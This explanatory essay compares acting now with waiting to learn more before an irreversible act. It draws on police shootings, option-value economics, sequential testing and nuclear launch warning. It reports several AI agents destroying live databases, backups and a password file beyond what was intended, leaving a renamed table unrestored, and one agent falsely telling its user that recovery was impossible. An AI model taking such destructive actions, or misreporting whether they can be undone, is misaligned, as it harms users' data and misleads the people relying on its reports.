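# Accepting risk or delay to learn more before an irreversible act

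## The choice between acting now and waiting to learn more

An agent, which may be a person, an organisation or a machine, sometimes has to decide whether to take an irreversible action before it knows which of several situations it faces. It can act immediately on its best guess, or wait to learn whether the action is necessary. Waiting may expose the agent or other people to the harm that the action would prevent. Police officers, planners, soldiers and, more recently, designers of autonomous software have to judge whether waiting is worth that risk.

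On 19 December 2025 a man ran from a traffic stop in Las Vegas after giving the police a false name. He crouched behind cars outside a dealership, reached into his waistband and held something black in both hands. Officers shouted "Gun!" One fired a Taser and another shot him in the arm with a pistol. The black object was a cellphone, and the man told investigators he had been trying to call his girlfriend (*Metro: Officer fired Taser at man moments before another shot him*, Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2025).

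The other case puts nobody's life at risk. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, set small AI models to work as agents on the databases of a fictional online shop. In one set of trials, the instruction began "Tidy up prod" (the shop's live data), listed the five tables that the shop's application uses, and said to remove anything else. The rest included a full backup copy of the orders, but the agent wasn't told what the copy was for or whether anyone relied on it. The agents followed the instruction literally and destroyed protected records in more than 80% of these trials on three common database systems.

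The officer and the software agent have the same three options. Each can act now, by shooting or by deleting the table. Each can decide never to act and accept whatever the object or the table turns out to be. Or each can take a holding action, a reversible step that keeps the other two options open. The officer might move behind a parked car and keep talking. The software agent might copy the table to another machine or ask its user what the table is.

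An agent that is unsure about part of a job can hold off on that part and still do the rest. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes the clean-up of a folder of five files, which included trash, project notes and the only copy of the passwords to a live system. A cautious agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted all five files. A temporary precaution can also go wrong if nobody follows it through. In one trial by Kaya and colleagues, an agent renamed the live orders table and never changed the name back. Every row was intact, but the table was scored as lost.

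### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is taking the irreversible act when there is no threat or need, and a miss is failing to act when there is one. Shooting a man who is holding only a phone is a false alarm, as is deleting a table that someone wanted. Holding fire while an armed man shoots is a miss.

Police forces have their own names for shootings prompted by a false alarm. The Los Angeles Police Department classed 30 of its 211 shootings between 2013 and 2017 as "perception only" shootings, according to *"Engineering Resilience" Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions*. An assistant sheriff in Los Angeles County preferred the term "cell phone shootings" and estimated that his department had 5 to 15 a year.

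Misses are harder to count, and so are the waits that turned out well. The California Department of Justice's *Use of Force Incident Reporting 2025* (2026) covers 633 civilians. Officers perceived 337 of them as armed, and the authorities confirmed that 279 of the 633 were. The difference of 58 may not be the number of false alarms, because the 279 may include people whom officers took to be unarmed. The figures also cover only incidents with a gunshot, a serious injury or a death, so they omit encounters in which an officer waited, saw a phone and let everyone go home.

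### Where the question arose

Economists treated the problem formally in the 1970s by asking whether to clear a forest whose value nobody yet knew. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* credits Arrow and Fisher, and Henry, all writing in 1974, with the idea of quasi-option value, the extra value of delaying an irreversible act when the planner will learn more later. In the 1980s, writers on policing argued that much needless police violence came from incompetence rather than malice, and that officers could avoid some of it by learning more about a scene beforehand and by staying concealed. Garrett and Stoughton (2017) want American courts to judge police use of force by the research on tactics done since then. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of an agent by reward, took up the question in the 2010s. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues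 (2017) built a small puzzle in which the shorter route to the goal pushes a box irreversibly into a corner, while a longer route leaves the box movable. The reward favoured the shorter route, but a score hidden from the agent deducted points for it. Later researchers built such deductions into the reward itself as irreversibility penalties.

### Degrees of irreversibility

An irreversible act is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only with far more effort or money than the act took. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses nearly the same definition for AI agents, calling an action irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating would take too much effort or money. The second condition makes irreversibility a matter of degree, and most of the well-known database disasters of the past two years fall somewhere in the middle.

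In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the teacher and programmer Alexey Grigorev describes telling an AI agent in February 2026 to delete some duplicate resources it had just created. The agent had loaded an old file that described his live systems, and it destroyed those instead, along with two and a half years of students' homework and the automatic backups. He had to reckon with the possibility that the loss was permanent until Amazon, his hosting company, found a copy he could not see from his account and restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion. He now pays about 10% more for hosting because he bought faster support during the night.

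Grigorev did not know at the time whether the deletion was irreversible. Others have wrongly judged whether a deletion could be undone. Kaya and colleagues recount how an agent at the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 and told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. In April 2026 an agent at the small firm PocketOS deleted the company's database and its backups with a single call, which took nine seconds according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The hosting provider still had its own copies. These recoveries should not be reassuring, because each came from a layer that the agent could not reach and had done nothing to make sure was there.

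Whether a deletion can be undone also depends on the system that carries it out. In the tests by Kaya and colleagues, agents working with full permissions destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 trials on the database Cassandra. The recovery drill restored them all, because Cassandra by default takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. On MySQL, as the researchers had set it up, 66 of 432 trials ended in permanent loss. A third system, ClickHouse, lets a user restore a dropped table for eight minutes, after which the loss may be permanent.

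*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five levels. The lowest level holds actions with no outside effect. Next come actions the agent can undo exactly, then actions it can make good at a known and bounded cost, then actions that need a human or an outside process to repair. The top level holds actions that nothing can recall, such as disclosing a secret. An action can be undone exactly only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Even then, undoing it can do harm. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file to its saved state after a second person had worked on it, they wiped out that person's work every time. The scale can also be hard to apply. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 ratings with the help of an AI and agreed with the draft label in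 only 75.

Shootings also vary in how permanent their harm is, and the man shot in the arm in Las Vegas left hospital the same day. But no one can count on hitting an arm, and a death cannot be undone. Waiting can be irreversible too, because an officer who waits may be killed before he can use anything he learns. A rule such as "never do what you cannot undo" therefore doesn't settle the choice. The OECD makes the same point about climate policy, where money spent on the wrong measures may be unrecoverable and warming during a delay may be irreversible. A software agent is in a better position because its user can restart it the next day, and in an ordinary clean-up nearly all the risk of irreversible harm comes from acting.

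### Two senses of "ambiguity"

In everyday speech, a situation is ambiguous when the facts are unclear, as when a police officer can't tell whether an object is a gun or a phone. Kaya and colleagues use the word this way when they call one of their tasks an "ambiguous cleanup". In decision theory, ambiguity has a narrower meaning: the agent doesn't know the probabilities either. If the officer knew from long records that the object is a gun in one out of five such calls, the facts would still be unclear, but the situation would not be ambiguous in the technical sense. From here on, an agent that does not know which state of affairs it faces is in an "unclear situation", and "ambiguity" refers only to unknown probabilities.

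A software agent is often unsure of its user's intention rather than of any fact about the files. In a test from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instruction went from archiving a single file to permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. That jump strongly suggested that something was wrong with the instruction, but the model, Gemini 3 Flash, carried it out without asking. One question to the user would have settled the matter, whereas the officer in Las Vegas could not count on resolving the uncertainty so easily.

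In most real cases, the agent doesn't know the probability but has an estimate based on what other people have said. Paul Taylor, a researcher on policing at the University of Colorado Denver, put officers through a simulated call in which a man pulls out a phone. Of the officers told that he might have a gun, 62% shot him, compared with 6% of those told that he seemed to be holding a phone, according to the Inlander's *Study: Cops with erroneous dispatch information more likely to shoot in error*. In a real case in March 2022, two Los Angeles officers who had heard that a man had a gun shot him almost at once, but he was holding a phone, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *LAPD officers were told a man had a gun and shot him* (2022).

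### Notation

Four symbols are enough to describe the choice. For the software agent, take another of the tasks that Kaya and colleagues set, in which the disk is 95% full and the user wants space freed now. (Several agents met that request by dropping the backup.)

| Symbol | Meaning | Officer | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the threat or need is real | the man is about to shoot | the disk will fill unless something goes |
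| H | harm of a false alarm | an unarmed man wounded or dead | records lost that someone needed |
| D | harm if a real threat is not stopped | the officer or a bystander shot | the shop stops working |
| q | chance that this harm falls during the delay, if the threat is real | he fires before the officer can see what he holds | the disk fills before the user answers |

Here, p is the chance of a threat, not the chance of a gun. In an experiment reported in *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*, Blair, Pollock and colleagues had officers face a suspect who was pointing a gun at the ground, so the officers knew the suspect was armed but not yet whether the suspect was a threat.

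Acting at once has an expected harm of (1 − p)H, because acting does harm only when the threat is not real. This assumes that the act works and that stopping a real threat causes no further harm. Never acting has an expected harm of pD. Waiting has an expected harm of pqD before the agent has learned anything. If p is one in ten and q is one in five, the harm occurs during the wait in one encounter out of fifty. Taking cover mainly lowers q, or the part of D that would fall on the officer, and does not change p.

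Even so, the OECD points out that there is nothing to gain from waiting if no further information is going to arrive.

### What waiting costs

Waiting can harm the agent. When American police forces began training officers to slow encounters down, officers feared that learning to hesitate would "get us killed", the criminologist Robin Engel told a conference of the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice. The danger is real. Of the 1,257 officers in the California Department of Justice figures for 2025, 224 were injured and five died, though the totals do not show how many had been waiting or whether acting sooner would have spared them.

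Waiting also takes time, whether or not there was ever a threat. In the box puzzle by Leike and colleagues, the agent loses one point per step, so the longer, careful route always scores worse on the visible reward. In working software, waiting interrupts the user. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of an AI agent on harmless tasks and found that their safety check would have stopped it to ask permission 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A user who has to answer that many requests may stop reading them.

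Waiting to learn more can also endanger third parties who, unlike the person deciding to wait, have not chosen to accept the risk. The City of Phoenix's *Critical Incident Briefing* (2026) describes officers who heard a man in an apartment rack a gun. They broke open a gate to get a woman and a child out, then backed away, took cover behind their vehicles, sent up a drone to watch his door and telephoned him to negotiate. He shot the drone. Distance and the vehicles gave the officers some protection but did not protect the neighbours, so the officers also began evacuating them. Several shots sounded before help arrived.

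## Working out what a delay is worth

A delay is worth the difference between the harm the agent expects if it makes its best choice now and the harm it expects if it waits, learns something and then chooses. Waiting is better if the second harm is lower.

Suppose an officer thinks there is a 20% chance that the man in front of him is about to shoot (p = 0.2). The officer counts shooting a harmless man and failing to stop a real attack as equally bad, at 100 units of harm each (H = D = 100). If the man is about to shoot, there is a 30% chance that he fires before the officer can see what he is holding (q = 0.3).

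Acting now then has an expected harm of 0.8 × 100 = 80, and never acting has one of 0.2 × 100 = 20. An officer who had to commit himself on the spot should therefore hold fire. Now suppose he waits and the wait ends with a perfect signal. He will then shoot only a man who is a real threat, and the one harm he can't avoid is an attack during the wait, which comes to 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6. The wait is worth 20 − 6 = 14. In symbols:

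value of waiting for a perfect signal = min[(1 − p)H, pD] − pqD

The first term is the smaller of the two harms open to an agent who must decide now. Comparing waiting with shooting instead would overstate what the delay is worth. It would give a reduction in harm of 80 − 6 = 74, but 60 of those 74 units come from not shooting a man who is probably harmless, which the officer could have done without learning anything.

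A software agent deciding whether to interrupt its user can go badly wrong if it compares asking with the wrong alternative. Suppose it thinks the user is as likely as not to want an old table gone. Deleting a table that someone needs is a loss of 100, leaving a useless one in place is a loss of 5, and there is no hurry, so q is zero. The expected loss is 50 from deleting the table and 2.5 from leaving it alone. Asking the user removes both risks, so the question is worth 2.5. If the interruption is a bigger loss to the user than that, the agent should leave the table in place without asking. An agent that compared asking with deleting would value the question at 50 and interrupt its user too often.

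Without further information, acting beats never acting only if p is greater than H/(H + D). This threshold is one half for the officer and about 95% for the software agent. Waiting is worth most near the threshold, where acting and never acting are about equally good. With the officer's other figures unchanged, the value of a perfect signal rises from 14 at p = 0.2 to 35 at p = 0.5, then falls. Above about p = 0.77 he does better to shoot at once, because the expected harm from waiting exceeds the expected harm from shooting a harmless man.

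The calculation assumes that p is known, though the agent may have no good grounds for any figure, and that the agent can look only once. It also gives harm to the officer the same weight as harm to anyone else, which is a moral judgement that can't be derived from arithmetic.

### A signal that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the officer looks first but still mistakes 10% of harmless men for threats and fails to recognise 5% of real threats. The table gives the expected harm of each choice after the look, excluding the 6 units incurred during the wait.

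| What he seems to see | He shoots | He holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| A threat | 8.0 | 13.3 |
| No threat | 72.0 | 0.7 |
| Total | 80.0 | 14.0 |

The 8.0 is the 80% chance that the man is harmless, times the 10% chance of mistaking him for a threat, times 100. The 13.3 is for the case in which the officer does nothing and the man is dangerous, has not yet fired and looks dangerous (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 100).

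An officer who shoots only if he seems to see a threat expects 14.7 units of harm. Of these, 6 come during the wait and 8.0 + 0.7 after the look. The wait is now worth 20 − 14.7 = 5.3. All the gain comes from the top row, where the look changes what he does and cuts the expected harm from 13.3 to 8.0. An instant look with the same error rates would be worth about 11, so the delay removes about half the value of the information.

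If he mistakes 20% of harmless men for threats, the 8.0 in the table becomes 16.0. Following the signal then gives an expected harm of 6 + 16 + 0.7 = 22.7, more than the 20 he would expect if he never shot. A careful officer who knew how often he was wrong would therefore hold fire even when he seemed to see a threat, since the expected harm is 13.3 if he holds fire and 16.0 if he shoots. That would bring his total expected harm back to 20, the same as if he never shot, so the look would have been worth nothing.

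The line falls at a false-alarm rate of about 16.6%. In Paul Taylor's simulated call, the officers' rate was well below this after an accurate report and far above it after a false report of a gun. But a report of a gun also gives an officer some reason to raise p, which would move the line up.

### Why free information cannot hurt

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that a rational agent should never turn down free information before making a choice. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds that Frank Ramsey anticipated the argument in an unpublished note, as did Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

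The table above already contains the reasoning. Without looking, the officer has to pick one column and accept its total, 80 or 14. After looking, he can pick the better entry in each row, 8.0 and then 0.7, which add up to 8.7. Each entry he picks is no larger than the one beside it, so their sum can't exceed the total of either column. Good's general version uses utility, where more is better:

Σₖ P(eₖ) maxₐ U(a | eₖ) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(eₖ) U(a | eₖ)

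Here the eₖ are the possible results of the observation, a is any available act, and U(a | eₖ) is the expected utility of that act given that result. On the left the agent chooses after seeing the result, and on the right it chooses beforehand. The two sides are equal if the same act is best whatever the result.

The proof assumes that the information is free and that observing does not change the situation. It also assumes that the agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, and then takes the act that looks best.

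A threatened agent breaks the first assumption by waiting. Good's argument guarantees that once the officer has waited, he does at least as well by looking as by not looking, but it doesn't guarantee that the information is worth the 6 units of harm during the wait. At p = 0.8, the harm from waiting rises to 24 units, compared with 20 from shooting at once, so even a perfect signal wouldn't justify the wait.

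Observing can also change what the agent is observing. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the harmless example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. If she first finds out who the villain is, she spoils the novel and chooses the biography, which she enjoys less than she would have enjoyed the unspoiled novel. The officer's risk is more serious. A man who notices that someone is trying to see his hands may fire sooner, and an officer who has been hit may be unable to shoot back, whereas the proof assumes that every act is still available after the observation. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, says the usual reply to supposed exceptions is that learning has a hidden disadvantage in those cases. That reply fits the officer's case quite well, because he can add the extra danger to q and recalculate.

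As for the assumption about Bayes' rule, the officer who shoots whenever he thinks he sees a gun, despite a false-alarm rate of 20%, has violated it. He would do better with no signal at all. The evidence does not have to be certain, however. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to agents who learn something only with some probability, as when an officer is fairly sure that he saw metal. The result does fail for some agents whose probabilities are imprecise, as Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?*

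A software agent that asks its user about a table before deleting it comes much closer to meeting Good's conditions. The question doesn't change the table, and the agent can still delete it when the answer arrives. The only drawback is that asking takes some of the user's time.

### Quasi-option value

Economists reached the same inequality by studying land use. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) restates the model of Arrow and Fisher and of Henry in simpler notation. A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of wild land, and she can't undo development. She knows what developing or preserving the land will yield in the first period, but the yield in the second depends on an unknown θ, such as the usefulness of a plant that grows there. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so her best choice in each period is to develop everything or nothing.

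Write B₁(1) and B₁(0) for the first-period benefits of developing and preserving, B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ) for the second-period benefits, and E for an expected value. The planner has three totals to compare:

- Develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]
- Preserve now and learn nothing before the second choice: B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}
- Preserve now and learn θ before the second choice: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

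Quasi-option value is the third total minus the second. It can't be negative because, as Good explained, choosing separately for each θ is at least as good as making one choice for all of them. The prospect of learning doesn't change the first total, since a planner who has already developed the land can't act on what is learned. So that prospect can strengthen the case for preserving the land for now, but can't weaken it.

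Fisher and Hanemann work through a partly hypothetical case involving a wild perennial relative of maize that resists several major viruses. A deliberate search had found it in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They assume a 25% chance that preserving the habitat leads to any benefit, and a best case worth $6.82 billion. On average, the future benefits are $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. Even so, the quasi-option value is $328 million. The planner should develop the land only if the immediate gain exceeds $328 million, while a planner who overlooked the chance of learning would develop it for any immediate gain.

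Estimates from real decisions are scarce and conflicting. The OECD describes a study by Bulte and colleagues of tropical forest in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty justified keeping more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa and found that the cost of committing now, instead of learning for another year, was more than 75% of what people would pay on average for the improvement.

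### The gain from learning and the gain from waiting

Quasi-option value measures what learning adds for an agent that is going to wait anyway. It leaves out any losses from the wait itself, so it differs from the net benefit of waiting, though the two are easily confused. The officer's figures show how much they can differ. In the column headed "Wait, learn nothing", he lets the same time pass and then makes his best choice without any new information.

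| p | Act now | Never act | Wait and learn | Wait, learn nothing | Quasi-option value | Net value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 20 | 6 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 60 | 18 | 58 | 40 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 80 | 24 | 44 | 20 | −4 |

At p = 0.2 he would hold fire anyway, so waiting does not increase the expected harm and the last two columns are the same. At p = 0.6 his best immediate choice is to shoot, with an expected harm of 40. Delaying the shot without learning anything adds the 18 units of harm expected during the wait. A perfect signal then saves 40, for a net gain of 22. At p = 0.8 the signal would still save 20 units, but he should not wait for it because the delay would add more harm than that.

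The economist A. M. Freeman confused the two quantities in 1984 when he appeared to dispute that quasi-option value is always positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, traced the disagreement to that confusion. They also pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that an act is wrong merely because it is irreversible. In their account, irreversibility lowers the benefits of the act, and the planner still has to weigh the remaining benefits against the costs.

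Investment theory has a measure of its own, which Dixit and Pindyck popularised in a 1994 book. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the best the agent can do when it may either act now or wait and learn, minus the best it can do when the choice is now or never. This Dixit-Pindyck option value therefore counts the effect of postponement as well as the gain from learning. For the officer it is 14 at p = 0.2 and 22 at p = 0.6. At p = 0.8 it is zero and not −4, because nobody has to use an option to wait. Where acting is the best immediate choice and waiting to learn is better still, as at p = 0.6, the two measures are related as follows:

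Dixit-Pindyck option value = quasi-option value + pure postponement value

The last term is what the agent would gain by acting later instead of now if it learned nothing in the meantime. For the officer, it is 40 − 58 = −18. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through an example with the same structure from Dixit and Pindyck's book. A factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for 200 now, and from next year they will sell for either 100 or 300 for ever, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building now is worth 600. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price has risen can expect 773. A firm that commits now to building next year, whatever the price, can expect 545. Learning is therefore worth 227 to a firm that waits, but the delay itself loses 55, which leaves a Dixit-Pindyck value of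 about 173.

The names can mislead anyone comparing sources. The OECD's manual uses "quasi-option value" for the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two immediate choices. This is the same as Dixit and Pindyck's measure whenever waiting is best. The calculation at the start of this section, which came to 14, used this subtraction.

Hanemann showed in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information in the whole decision and is never less than it. Fisher and Hanemann explain that quasi-option value is the value of information on condition that the agent waits. At p = 0.6, quasi-option value is 40 and the value of information in the whole decision is 22.

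*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* disputes even the claim that quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information. If a project is unprofitable today but likely to pay later, postponing it has value even without new information, and the Dixit-Pindyck value can then exceed the quasi-option value. This objection works only if the value of information is the same as the Dixit-Pindyck value. Fisher and Hanemann's definition lets the uninformed planner postpone too, so any gain from postponement alone cancels when the uninformed planner's expected value is subtracted from the informed planner's, and the claim holds. The dispute doesn't affect the officer, because letting time pass without learning never reduces his expected harm.

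### When irreversibility is no reason to wait

If no information is coming, quasi-option value is zero and the agent should make its best choice at once. An officer who retreats to where he can't see the man's hands may be safer, but he is no more likely to tell a phone from a gun.

Information has no value if it could not change the choice. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, shows that the prospect of better information favours restraint only if some possible messages would lead the planner to go ahead and others would lead her to stop. The look with a 20% false-alarm rate fails this test, because the officer should hold fire whatever he seems to see. A software agent's question also fails it if the user is asleep and the agent will delete the table unless the user objects within a minute.

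Sometimes only the act itself can produce the information. Fisher and Hanemann's earlier paper gives the example of oil off the coast of California, where nobody can know whether a structure holds commercial quantities until someone drills. This strengthens the case for carrying out at least part of the irreversible act. They think such cases are less common than they look, since research on the medical uses of a forest's plants does not require cutting the forest down. When they do arise, a small or reversible trial may be enough. A software agent can rename a table instead of deleting it and see what stops working, as long as it then changes the name back.

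Waiting may also be irreversible. The planner in Arrow and Fisher's model gives up some income by waiting but still has both choices in the second period, whereas the officer may not reach the second period. If a real attack is certain to come before he can learn anything (q = 1), waiting is exactly as bad as never acting, and the information is useless to him. When acting and waiting can both cause irreversible losses, the agent has to compare the size and probability of each loss.

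### Epstein's condition

Better information can't make an immediate shot more attractive, even when waiting may be fatal. The expected harm of shooting now doesn't depend on what the officer would have seen a moment later, and a better signal that arrives no later can lower the expected harm of waiting but can't raise it. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves more generally that in all-or-nothing choices where waiting leaves both options open, an agent that would wait for a poor signal would also wait for a better one. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

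The analysis is harder when the agent chooses an amount, such as how much farmland to pave or how much money to spend. Let x be the amount the agent chooses first, and let ξ be the set of probabilities it will hold when it makes its second choice. J(x, ξ) is the expected utility of choosing x and then making the best second choice given ξ. Epstein's condition concerns the slope of J with respect to x, which is the value of one more unit of x. If the slope is a convex function of ξ, better information never lowers the best x. If the slope is concave, better information never raises it. If the slope is neither, better information can raise or lower the best x.

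The reason is that more informative news spreads out the probabilities the agent might end up with, even though the agent can't expect them in advance to move in any particular direction. Spreading out a function's inputs in this way raises its average value if the function is convex and lowers it if the function is concave.

Epstein applies this to a planner who is paving farmland for highways, with x as the amount of land left unpaved. Keeping one more acre adds no value in the second period if the planner will then want to pave it anyway. If she will want to keep it, its value rises linearly with the probabilities in its favour. A function that is flat and then rises is convex, so better information leads her to keep more farmland now.

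Someone who will soon know more about her investments may spend more in the meantime, even though spending is irreversible because money spent is gone. Epstein finds two opposing effects. Better information gives her a reason to save more, since she will be able to use the money well. It also lets her get more from each unit of money she saves, so she can worry less about the future and spend more now. Which effect is larger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how fast an extra unit of money loses its value to her as she gets richer. Better information makes her save more if this measure is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1.

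For example, a saver with a relative risk aversion of 2 divides her money over three periods and gives them equal weight. Her savings earn nothing between the first period and the second. After that they either quadruple or shrink to four ninths, with equal chances. By Epstein's formulas, she saves 67.9% of her money in the first period if she will learn the return only at the end, and 67.3% if she will learn it before she decides what to spend in the second period. The prospect of learning sooner therefore leads her to spend slightly more, not less, in the first period, and she can't undo that spending.

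Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that such exceptions are rare. Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a decision that fails it may still show the irreversibility effect. They regard the two genuine violations they discuss as special cases of little practical importance. *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* links failures of the effect to a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is a reluctance to shift consumption from one period to another. A saver with high risk aversion in Epstein's model has that reluctance. The exception could therefore matter to someone deciding how fast to run down a reserve, but it doesn't apply to a single shot or to the deletion of a single table.

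## Deciding when to stop waiting

An officer who has taken one look can often take another, so he needs a stopping rule to determine when to end the wait and which way to decide. The best-known rule came from weapons testing in the Second World War. A US Navy captain complained that ordnance trials wasted ammunition because an experienced officer could often see the result long before the gunners had fired the planned number of rounds. The statistician Abraham Wald took up the problem, and his *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) set out a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

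### The sequential probability ratio test

For each observation, the agent works out a likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if the threat is real, divided by how probable it is if there is no threat. Suppose that at any given look three in four real attackers have a hand out of sight, but only one in four harmless people do. A hidden hand then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and two visible hands have a ratio of 1/3. The agent multiplies the ratios together as the observations arrive. If α is the false-alarm rate it will tolerate and β is the miss rate, Wald's rule is approximately:

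- Act if the product reaches (1 − β)/α.
- Stand down if the product falls to β/(1 − α).
- Otherwise, look again.

If the agent allows 1% false alarms and 5% misses, the upper limit is 95. When the product reaches 95, the observations so far are 95 times as probable if the threat is real as if it isn't. An agent that acts only at 95 or above is therefore at most one ninety-fifth as likely to act against a harmless person as against a real attacker. Since it acts against about 95% of real attackers, it acts against at most about 1% of harmless people.

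The lower limit is about 1/20. Four threatening looks in a row give a product of 81 and five give 243, so the officer acts after the fifth. Three reassuring looks in a row give 1/27, so he stands down. If he will accept only 0.01% false alarms, the lower limit hardly changes, but the upper limit rises to 9,500 and he needs nine threatening looks in a row before he acts.

The extra looks expose him to a real attacker for longer. If such an attacker has a 2% chance of striking during each look, the chance of a strike is about 10% within five looks (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 17% within nine. An unbroken run of threatening looks is the fastest way to the upper limit. But a real attacker will show both hands at about one look in four, and each such look cancels a threatening one, so reaching the limit usually takes longer.

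| | 1% false alarms allowed | 0.01% allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening looks needed, if unbroken | 5 | 9 |
| Chance that a real attacker strikes during that run | 10% | 17% |
| Average looks at a real attacker, with mixed signs | 9.4 | 17.1 |
| Chance that he strikes before the officer decides | 17% | 29% |
| Average looks at a harmless person | 5.9 | 6.0 |

The stricter rule barely lengthens the wait when the person is harmless, and nearly all of its downside comes in encounters where the threat is real.

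Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, whether or not the threat is real. A particular run can still be long. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and share the same probability distribution. Without those assumptions, nobody knows the best test, although Wald's is close to the best when the tolerated error rates are very small, according to a review of the theory in *Universal tradeoff relation between speed, uncertainty, and dissipation in nonequilibrium stationary states* (2021).

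To find the probability of a threat, the agent has to multiply the product by the odds it started with. An officer who starts at p = 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4, and five threatening looks bring him to 243 to 4, or about 98%. If he had started at one in 10,000, the same five looks would bring him to only about 2%. Wald's limits control the agent's error rates with harmless people and with attackers, but they don't guarantee that it is probably right when it acts, and when threats are rare it may well be wrong.

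### Why the limits should move closer together

Wald's two limits stay fixed however long the test runs. This makes sense if each observation adds the same risk or delay and the agent can keep observing indefinitely, but not near a deadline, because the agent will soon have to decide on whatever evidence it has.

If the officer from the earlier calculations faces H = D = 100 units of harm, and his looks have the likelihood ratios above, his threshold for acting at the deadline is 50%. With one free look left, he should take it only if p is between 25% and 75%, because outside that range no result could move p across 50%. With two looks left the range is 10% to 90%, and with three it is about 4% to 96%. The range therefore narrows toward 50% as his looks run out.

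The effect is the same when looking does more harm. If the last look does 10 units of harm, it is worth taking only when the probability of a real threat is between 35% and 65%, and at 25 units it is never worth taking. If the harm is instead a 10% risk that a real attacker strikes during the look, the range is about 27% to 70%. The upper limit moves further than the lower one here because looking is dangerous only if the threat is real.

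*Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) proves a similar result for a test with a maximum number of observations: the best upper limit never rises as the observations run out. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) studies the case where the deadline is random. An agent should narrow its limits if the danger is growing, but if the danger is the same at every observation and there is no final deadline, it has no reason to narrow them merely because time has passed.

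A deadline alone does not make an agent decide early. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines tests that earn the same reward for acting at any time up to the deadline. For one standard problem, testing the mean of normally distributed measurements, the best such test never acts before the last moment, because acting sooner earns no extra reward and may lose information. So if delay does harm, the agent has to count that harm separately.

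### How waits go wrong

An agent without a stopping rule tends to wait until something frightens it or someone else decides. One sign that the rule is missing is that nobody can say beforehand which observation would end the wait. Another is a limit that moves after each result, as when an officer resolves to withdraw if a man reaches for his waistband, then gives him one more chance when he does. A limit may change over time, but the agent should decide how it will change before seeing the evidence.

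A second fault is to count the same evidence several times. Seeing a hand stay in a pocket through five glances is little more than one observation, but multiplying by 3 for each glance turns a likelihood ratio of 3 into 243. Four officers who heard the same radio call have only one report of a gun. Reports from one source often agree in their details, including the wrong ones, while an independent source reports nothing. To check for this, the agent can ask what single mistake would produce all the reports.

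People can also keep waiting after the useful information has run out. The sign is that their estimate has stopped changing, as when an officer keeps watching a closed door. Unless he can move to a better window or get someone to telephone the man inside, he will learn nothing by watching longer.

### The minutes before a nuclear attack lands

All of these problems arise in planning for the time between a warning of nuclear attack and the moment the warheads arrive. A Russian land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine could take much less. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how American forces would use the time. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground radars can pick up land-based missiles about ten minutes after launch. Officers add more senior people to a conference call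 until they reach the president, who would have less than ten minutes to decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates twelve minutes at most. American missiles in silos can launch two minutes after the order, and nobody can recall or disarm them after that.

Launch on warning means firing those missiles before the incoming warheads land. Planners also call it launch under attack, though some reserve that term for a launch after stronger confirmation of the attack. The alternative is to ride out the attack, absorbing the first strike and retaliating later.

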